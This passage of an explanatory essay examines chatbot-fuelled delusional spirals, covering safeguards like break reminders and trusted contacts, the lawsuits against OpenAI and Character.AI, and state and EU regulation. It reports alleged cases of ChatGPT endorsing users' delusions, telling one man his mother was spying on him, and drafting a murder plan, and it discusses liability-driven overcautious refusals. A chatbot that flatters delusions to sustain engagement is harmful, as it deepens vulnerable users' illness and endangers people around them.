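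Therapists who treat psychosis with cognitive behavioural therapy usually begin without disputing or endorsing the belief. They acknowledge the distress, ask what happened and how the person came to explain it that way, and later help the person weigh other explanations. Saying "that sounds frightening" accepts the person's fear without agreeing that someone is after them. The careful reply about medication in Shi and colleagues' study similarly acknowledges that a search for a deeper self can feel empowering, then warns that stopping medication without guidance can be risky and recommends talking to a clinician.

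OpenAI's sample reply is more direct. A terrified user writes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. ChatGPT acknowledges his fear, tells him plainly that no aircraft can do that, suggests calming exercises, and encourages him to talk to a friend or a professional. It ends with "Let's keep talking." This invitation may help someone who is alone and frightened at night, but it also keeps the conversation going.

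In difficult mental health conversations, clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Their ratings agreed only 71–77% of the time, so developers often have no settled right answer to train towards. OpenAI hasn't reported whether the better replies calmed users or weakened delusions.

### Breaks and limits

People eventually get tired or irritated and end a conversation, but a chatbot can go on indefinitely. Augustin and colleagues think this lack of limits helps allow delusions to develop. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced reminders during long ChatGPT sessions. According to Entrepreneur's *Is Your ChatGPT Session Going On Too Long?*, the sample message read, "is this a good time for a break?", and the user could dismiss it by clicking "Keep chatting". OpenAI's announcements don't report any effect on how long people stay.

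A break can help the user without changing the model. He may sleep or have dinner with somebody who thinks his theory is nonsense. But if he returns to the same chat, the context will be unchanged.

A firm limit would do more. Two hours a day would have reduced Brooks's 300 hours over three weeks to 42, unless he had moved to another app. It would also cut off a programmer in the middle of a job, or someone in a crisis who has nobody else to talk to at that hour. A limit on each conversation would disrupt users less, but they could evade it more easily by copying the important parts into the next one. Character.AI, which offers chatbots with fictional personalities, has restricted the type of conversation instead. Moore and colleagues note that it announced an end to open-ended role-play for users under 18.

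### Bringing in other people

Other people can supply evidence that the chatbot doesn't control. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), lets an adult name someone for the company to alert. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, with a target of one hour, and decide whether to send the alert. The alert gives the general reason for concern but none of the chat. Like the safety summaries, the feature doesn't cover delusions.

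A user can also ask another person, though the choice of person matters, as Brooks's enthusiastic friends showed. Someone who knows the subject can check a discovery, while a relative may be a better judge of whether the user is sleeping, even without understanding the subject.

Augustin and colleagues mention digital advance statements for people who have been ill before. A patient who is well can agree with a clinician on how to use chatbots and what others should do if the warning signs return.

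| Change | Who has introduced it | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting risk across turns and chats | OpenAI, for self-harm and violence | Safer replies in OpenAI's tests |
| Handing over to a safer model | OpenAI | No separate figures |
| Break reminders | OpenAI | None reported |
| No open-ended role-play for under-18s | Character.AI | None reported |
| Alerting a chosen person | OpenAI, for self-harm | None reported |

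### Objections

Detection will produce many false alarms because psychosis is rare. Suppose software catches 99% of the users who show signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. OpenAI estimates that about 700 in every million weekly users show such signs. Among a million users, the software would correctly flag 693 and wrongly flag 9,993, so about fourteen out of fifteen alarms would be false. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and compares it to screening for a rare disease. A false alarm does little harm if it only makes the chatbot's replies slightly more careful, but it could do a healthy user serious harm if it sends a message to his sister.

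The same systems require a company to monitor private conversations. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI wrote that human reviewers examine the conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others, and may refer imminent threats to the police. It was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because it considered those conversations especially private. People who know that staff may read their chats may confide less, including those who have confided in nobody else. Someone who already believes he is under surveillance would take a notice that reviewers are looking at his messages as confirmation.

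Adults also have a right to hold odd beliefs and to spend their evenings as they like. This objection counts most against firm limits and least against remedies people choose for themselves, such as a trusted contact, a memory setting or an advance statement. But people would have to set these up before the spiral begins, because someone who is sure he has made a great discovery has no reason to.

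Fiction and religion are harder to deal with. A novelist may write forty messages in the voice of a man who hears angels, and a believer may describe an answered prayer. Clinicians can find out whether a person's community shares the belief, but software often has only the text. It could ask whether the user is writing a story, although people in a spiral sometimes present their beliefs as fiction. Banning role-play would avoid this problem, but it would also take away something that many people enjoy safely.

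Some users will also lose a companion they valued. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million users, that would be 1.2 million people, about twice as many as show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For attached users, starting a fresh chat without memory, or being suddenly switched to a more reserved model, may feel like a bereavement. Someone whose only regular conversation is with a chatbot may be both at high risk from a spiral and least able to cope when the chatbot changes. A company could reduce the shock by announcing changes in advance and letting people keep their old conversations, but in a spiral those conversations keep the delusion going.

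## Whom do courts and regulators hold responsible?

A court has to decide whether a company did something wrong and whether that wrong harmed a particular person, and it can do so without a general theory of delusional spirals. Most of the American lawsuits allege defective design, failure to warn and negligence, and each claim relies on a somewhat different account of where the harm comes from.

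### What a plaintiff has to prove

In California, a plaintiff can prove defective design by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. Under strict liability, the company then has to pay even if it was careful. A design defect claim fits the view that the harm comes from the model's disposition, and plaintiffs could support it with tests in which a different model endorsed far fewer delusions in the same conversations. The claim can also cover harm that comes from the interaction if a feature the company built, such as memory, causes it.

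Failure to warn means the company knew or should have known of a danger and didn't tell users. A chatbot could be reasonably safe for most people and still need a warning for anyone who talks to it ten hours a day, so this claim fits the interaction account well. But the plaintiff has to show that a warning would have made a difference, which is difficult when a belief resists evidence. Allan Brooks is better placed than most to show this, because someone who asked for more than 50 reality checks would probably have paid attention to a warning.

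A negligence claim concerns the company's conduct, such as releasing a model without reasonable testing. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), by three former officials of US consumer protection agencies, lists questions that would help decide such a case. The questions include what a company knew about sycophancy before a release, whether it had compared short sessions with long ones that used memory, and whether it had tested how sycophancy affected user growth. Most of the answers are in company files, which plaintiffs can demand in a lawsuit but outside researchers usually can't.

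All three claims also require causation. Courts generally ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, which need not be the only cause. A user therefore has a good claim if they became psychotic only because the chatbot's influence came on top of lost sleep. If the lost sleep alone would have made them psychotic, they could claim at most for a worse episode. The user's vulnerability alone is no defence, because a long-standing rule says that a defendant takes the victim as it finds him. A careless driver who hits a man with brittle bones, for example, has to pay for all the fractures. To defeat a claim on causation, a company therefore needs the strong version of the sceptics' argument, that this user would have become deluded without the chatbot.

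### The lawsuits over delusions

On 6 November 2025, seven plaintiffs sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in California. Four sued over the deaths of relatives. The other three, Brooks, Jacob Irwin and Hannah Madden, sued over their own injuries. Irwin alleges that ChatGPT convinced him he had discovered a way to travel faster than light, and Madden alleges that it encouraged her to leave her job.

Their lawyers asked for a single judge to manage these suits and an earlier one filed by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. According to their petition, included with San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), all eight cases concern GPT-4o and harm from April 2025 onwards. The lawyers blame stored memories, human-like mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, prompts to keep talking and round-the-clock availability. Some of these are features of the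 model and others of the product around it, so the plaintiffs haven't committed to one explanation.

The petition attributes "AI-related delusional disorder" to all eight users, including Raine. This is the lawyers' phrase, not a diagnosis, so it doesn't establish that all eight were deluded.

In February 2026 the court coordinated twelve cases, with OpenAI's support and over the objections of the Raines and one other plaintiff. By 1 December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Coordination saves the parties from questioning the same witnesses repeatedly, but it does not determine fault.

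The other objector was First County Bank, the executor for Suzanne Adams. In August 2025 her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed her and then himself. The bank's suit alleges that ChatGPT convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose". Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports the estate's allegations that ChatGPT told him that he wasn't crazy, that he had computer chips in his brain, and that his mother was spying on him and had tried to kill him. The complaint also says he was "more than ready to believe" in this picture of the world, and mentions a divorce and alcohol abuse. The estate's lawyers in effect concede that he was vulnerable but insist that he would not have killed anyone without the chatbot.

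OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the second suit because the state case covered the same events. On 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused Adams's death by encouraging delusions is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's suicide. The ruling was procedural, but it means two courts could reach different conclusions about the same conversations. The Daily Journal (2026) reports that both suits claim strict liability, negligence, wrongful death and unfair competition.

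Adams's estate has an advantage over most plaintiffs because California courts reduce damages by the injured person's share of the fault, and nobody suggests that she caused her son's delusions. A warning in the app would have reached only him, so the estate's case depends more on ChatGPT's responses to him than on whether OpenAI warned its users.

More cases followed in 2026:

- Dupré (2026), in *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic*, reports a suit alleging that ChatGPT stoked the religious delusions of an Alabama woman who died after walking onto an interstate.
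- Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes one by a man with bipolar disorder, who alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions he already had.
- Mariah Hill and Garrett Works sued in October over what their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) call AI-induced psychosis. Hill had wanted to communicate with someone who had died, much like Ms A. in the case report.
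- Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then drew up a plan for murdering him.

In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fuelled the delusions of a former boyfriend who was stalking her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended and to give her lawyers his chat logs. OpenAI said it had suspended the account the day before she sued, when it first learned of the situation, but her lawyer said the company had refused to act for months. The order didn't require any change to the model, and it wouldn't stop the man from using another company's chatbot.

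### How the companies defend themselves

OpenAI stated its position on cause most clearly in its answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, filed in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and he told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. The company can make a similar argument about any user who was ill before the chats began, but the argument will be harder to make in a case like that of Brooks, who reports no history of mental illness. A count of referrals is also weak evidence by itself, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and endorse a delusion in the next.

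Companies also argue that product liability doesn't apply to them. Courts have usually treated software as a service, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out, and it is unclear whether they will extend strict liability to language models. If they don't, plaintiffs can still claim negligence but will have to show that the company was careless.

Character.AI raised this objection in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, an earlier case over a teenager's suicide. Slides from George Mason University quote its lawyers, who also compared the claim to dismissed suits about music, films and video games and argued that the First Amendment protects chatbot output as speech. In May 2025 the judge let the design and warning claims proceed without deciding whether a chatbot is a product. Mondaq reports that the parties then settled before any ruling on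 the merits.

When a user harms somebody else, the company may also deny that it owed the victim any duty. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* covers a suit over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, though delusion is not the issue in that suit. OpenAI argued that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. That argument might be less convincing in the Adams case if the logs show that ChatGPT discussed the eventual victim as an enemy.

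Liability was still unsettled in late 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes the families in San Francisco as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

### The attorneys general

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general of US states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Character Technologies, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". In the letter, "delusional" describes an output that is false or likely to mislead the user, not the user's state of mind. The attorneys general asked the companies to test for both kinds of output before releasing a model, warn users about them, and let independent auditors publish findings without the company's approval. They also wanted companies to notify users exposed to harmful outputs, much as companies notify customers of a data breach. The companies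 had until 16 January 2026 to commit to these changes.

The letter covers all three levels of intervention: testing for the model, incident-handling procedures for the product, and warnings for the user. Unlike the companion chatbot laws, it also treats sycophancy as a hazard in itself, but it has no legal force.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main charge in the October suits is deception. The states allege that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe even though the chatbot encouraged paranoia, delusions and suicide, among other harms. They cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to increase engagement and dependence.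 By 17 November, California's attorney general had also sued, accusing the company of deceptive safety claims and of developing models that could endanger the public (KSBY, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

These suits avoid much of the difficulty over causation. To prove deception, a state generally has to show that a company's claims were likely to mislead consumers, not that ChatGPT made a particular person psychotic. But a company can correct a misleading claim by changing either the product or the claim, so if a state wins only on deception, OpenAI might tone down its advertising and leave the chatbot as it is.

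### Laws on chatbot conversations

Legislators have mostly regulated what a chatbot discloses and how it handles suicide.

| Rule | Status | Main requirements | What it regulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law | In force since November 2025 | Detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help; state that the chatbot isn't human at the start and every three hours | Conduct in conversation; information |
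| California's companion chatbot law (SB 243) | In force since January 2026 | Follow a suicide protocol; disclose that it is AI if users might be misled; remind known minors every three hours to take a break | Conduct in conversation; information |
| California's AB 1064 | Vetoed in October 2025 | Keep from children any companion chatbot likely to put validation ahead of accuracy or safety | The model's disposition |
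| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force since February 2025 | No manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour and cause significant harm | Design and effects |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | In force since August 2026 | Tell people that they are dealing with an AI | Information |

None of these rules contains the word "sycophancy". AB 1064 came closest by effectively defining it, but Governor Gavin Newsom feared that the bill was broad enough to keep minors from using chatbots altogether.

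The two state laws would have done little for Brooks. He knew that ChatGPT was an AI, he was an adult, and the spiral was about mathematics and surveillance, not suicide. New York's rule would have reminded him about five times in a fourteen-hour day that he wasn't talking to a person, but he needed to know that his results were worthless.

It is also uncertain which products these laws cover. California's applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and it excludes those used only for purposes such as customer service. A general assistant can fit either description, depending on who is using it. *Emma v. Google*, filed in November 2026, may help settle this. It brings a claim under the California law on behalf of a 13-year-old who used Gemini on a school laptop, where it had appeared in her search results (EdTech Law Center, *Emma v. Google*, 2026).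 California's law lets injured users sue for damages, whereas New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

Europe's ban on manipulation may be broader than either state law because it isn't limited to suicide or companion products. It covers techniques that distort behaviour, even if that was not the aim. But the techniques must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive, and a company could argue that sycophancy is an accidental result of training. A separate ban on systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation might protect some users with a psychotic illness.

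The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may matter more. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product, and covers medically recognised psychological harm. A court can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The company then has to rebut the presumption. A claimant in a European version of the Brooks case would therefore not have to argue over whether ChatGPT is a product, and might find causation easier to prove.

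### Would liability make chatbots safer?

The main argument for liability is that a company may lose customers if it makes its chatbot more candid, because users tend to prefer an agreeable chatbot to one that challenges them. Having to pay damages would give companies a reason to make their chatbots more candid anyway. Courts also have an advantage over legislators because they don't have to write a general definition of excessive agreement. A jury can read the conversation and decide whether a reasonable company would have allowed it.

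Critics worry that companies will protect themselves in the cheapest way, with disclaimers and refusals. A notice under the text box costs almost nothing and could help defeat a failure-to-warn claim, though there is little evidence that such notices stop delusional spirals. Refusals can also do harm, but a lonely person who gets a helpline number instead of a useful conversation has nobody to sue. Delusions are rare enough that most of the people flagged by a fairly accurate detector would be healthy. A company that is liable for missed cases but not for false alarms will tend to make its detector too sensitive.

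Liability can also discourage companies from looking for problems. If OpenAI measures how often long chats reinforce delusions and finds a high rate, plaintiffs can use the figure to show that the company knew of the danger. The independent audits that the attorneys general demanded would partly solve this, since a company can't avoid learning what an auditor publishes.

Which fear comes true probably depends on which claims succeed. If plaintiffs win by arguing failure to warn, companies would have a reason to add warnings. Wins for defective design claims would put more pressure on companies to change the model itself, especially if the plaintiff could point to a competitor's chatbot that handled the same messages better. Courts that weigh a design's risks against its benefits should also give a company some credit for conversations that help people, which reduces the incentive to make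 the chatbot refuse.

So far, the safeguards largely match the legal threats. The first suit against OpenAI over a user's death was about suicide, and the California and New York laws require suicide protocols. OpenAI's safety summaries and trusted contacts cover self-harm but not delusions. This may be partly because suicidal messages are easier to recognise and more urgent. But a company also has more reason to build a safeguard if a court or statute might punish it for not having one, and no court has yet ordered a company to pay damages for a delusion alone. Brooks's suit, in which the main injury is the delusion, could lead to the first such award.
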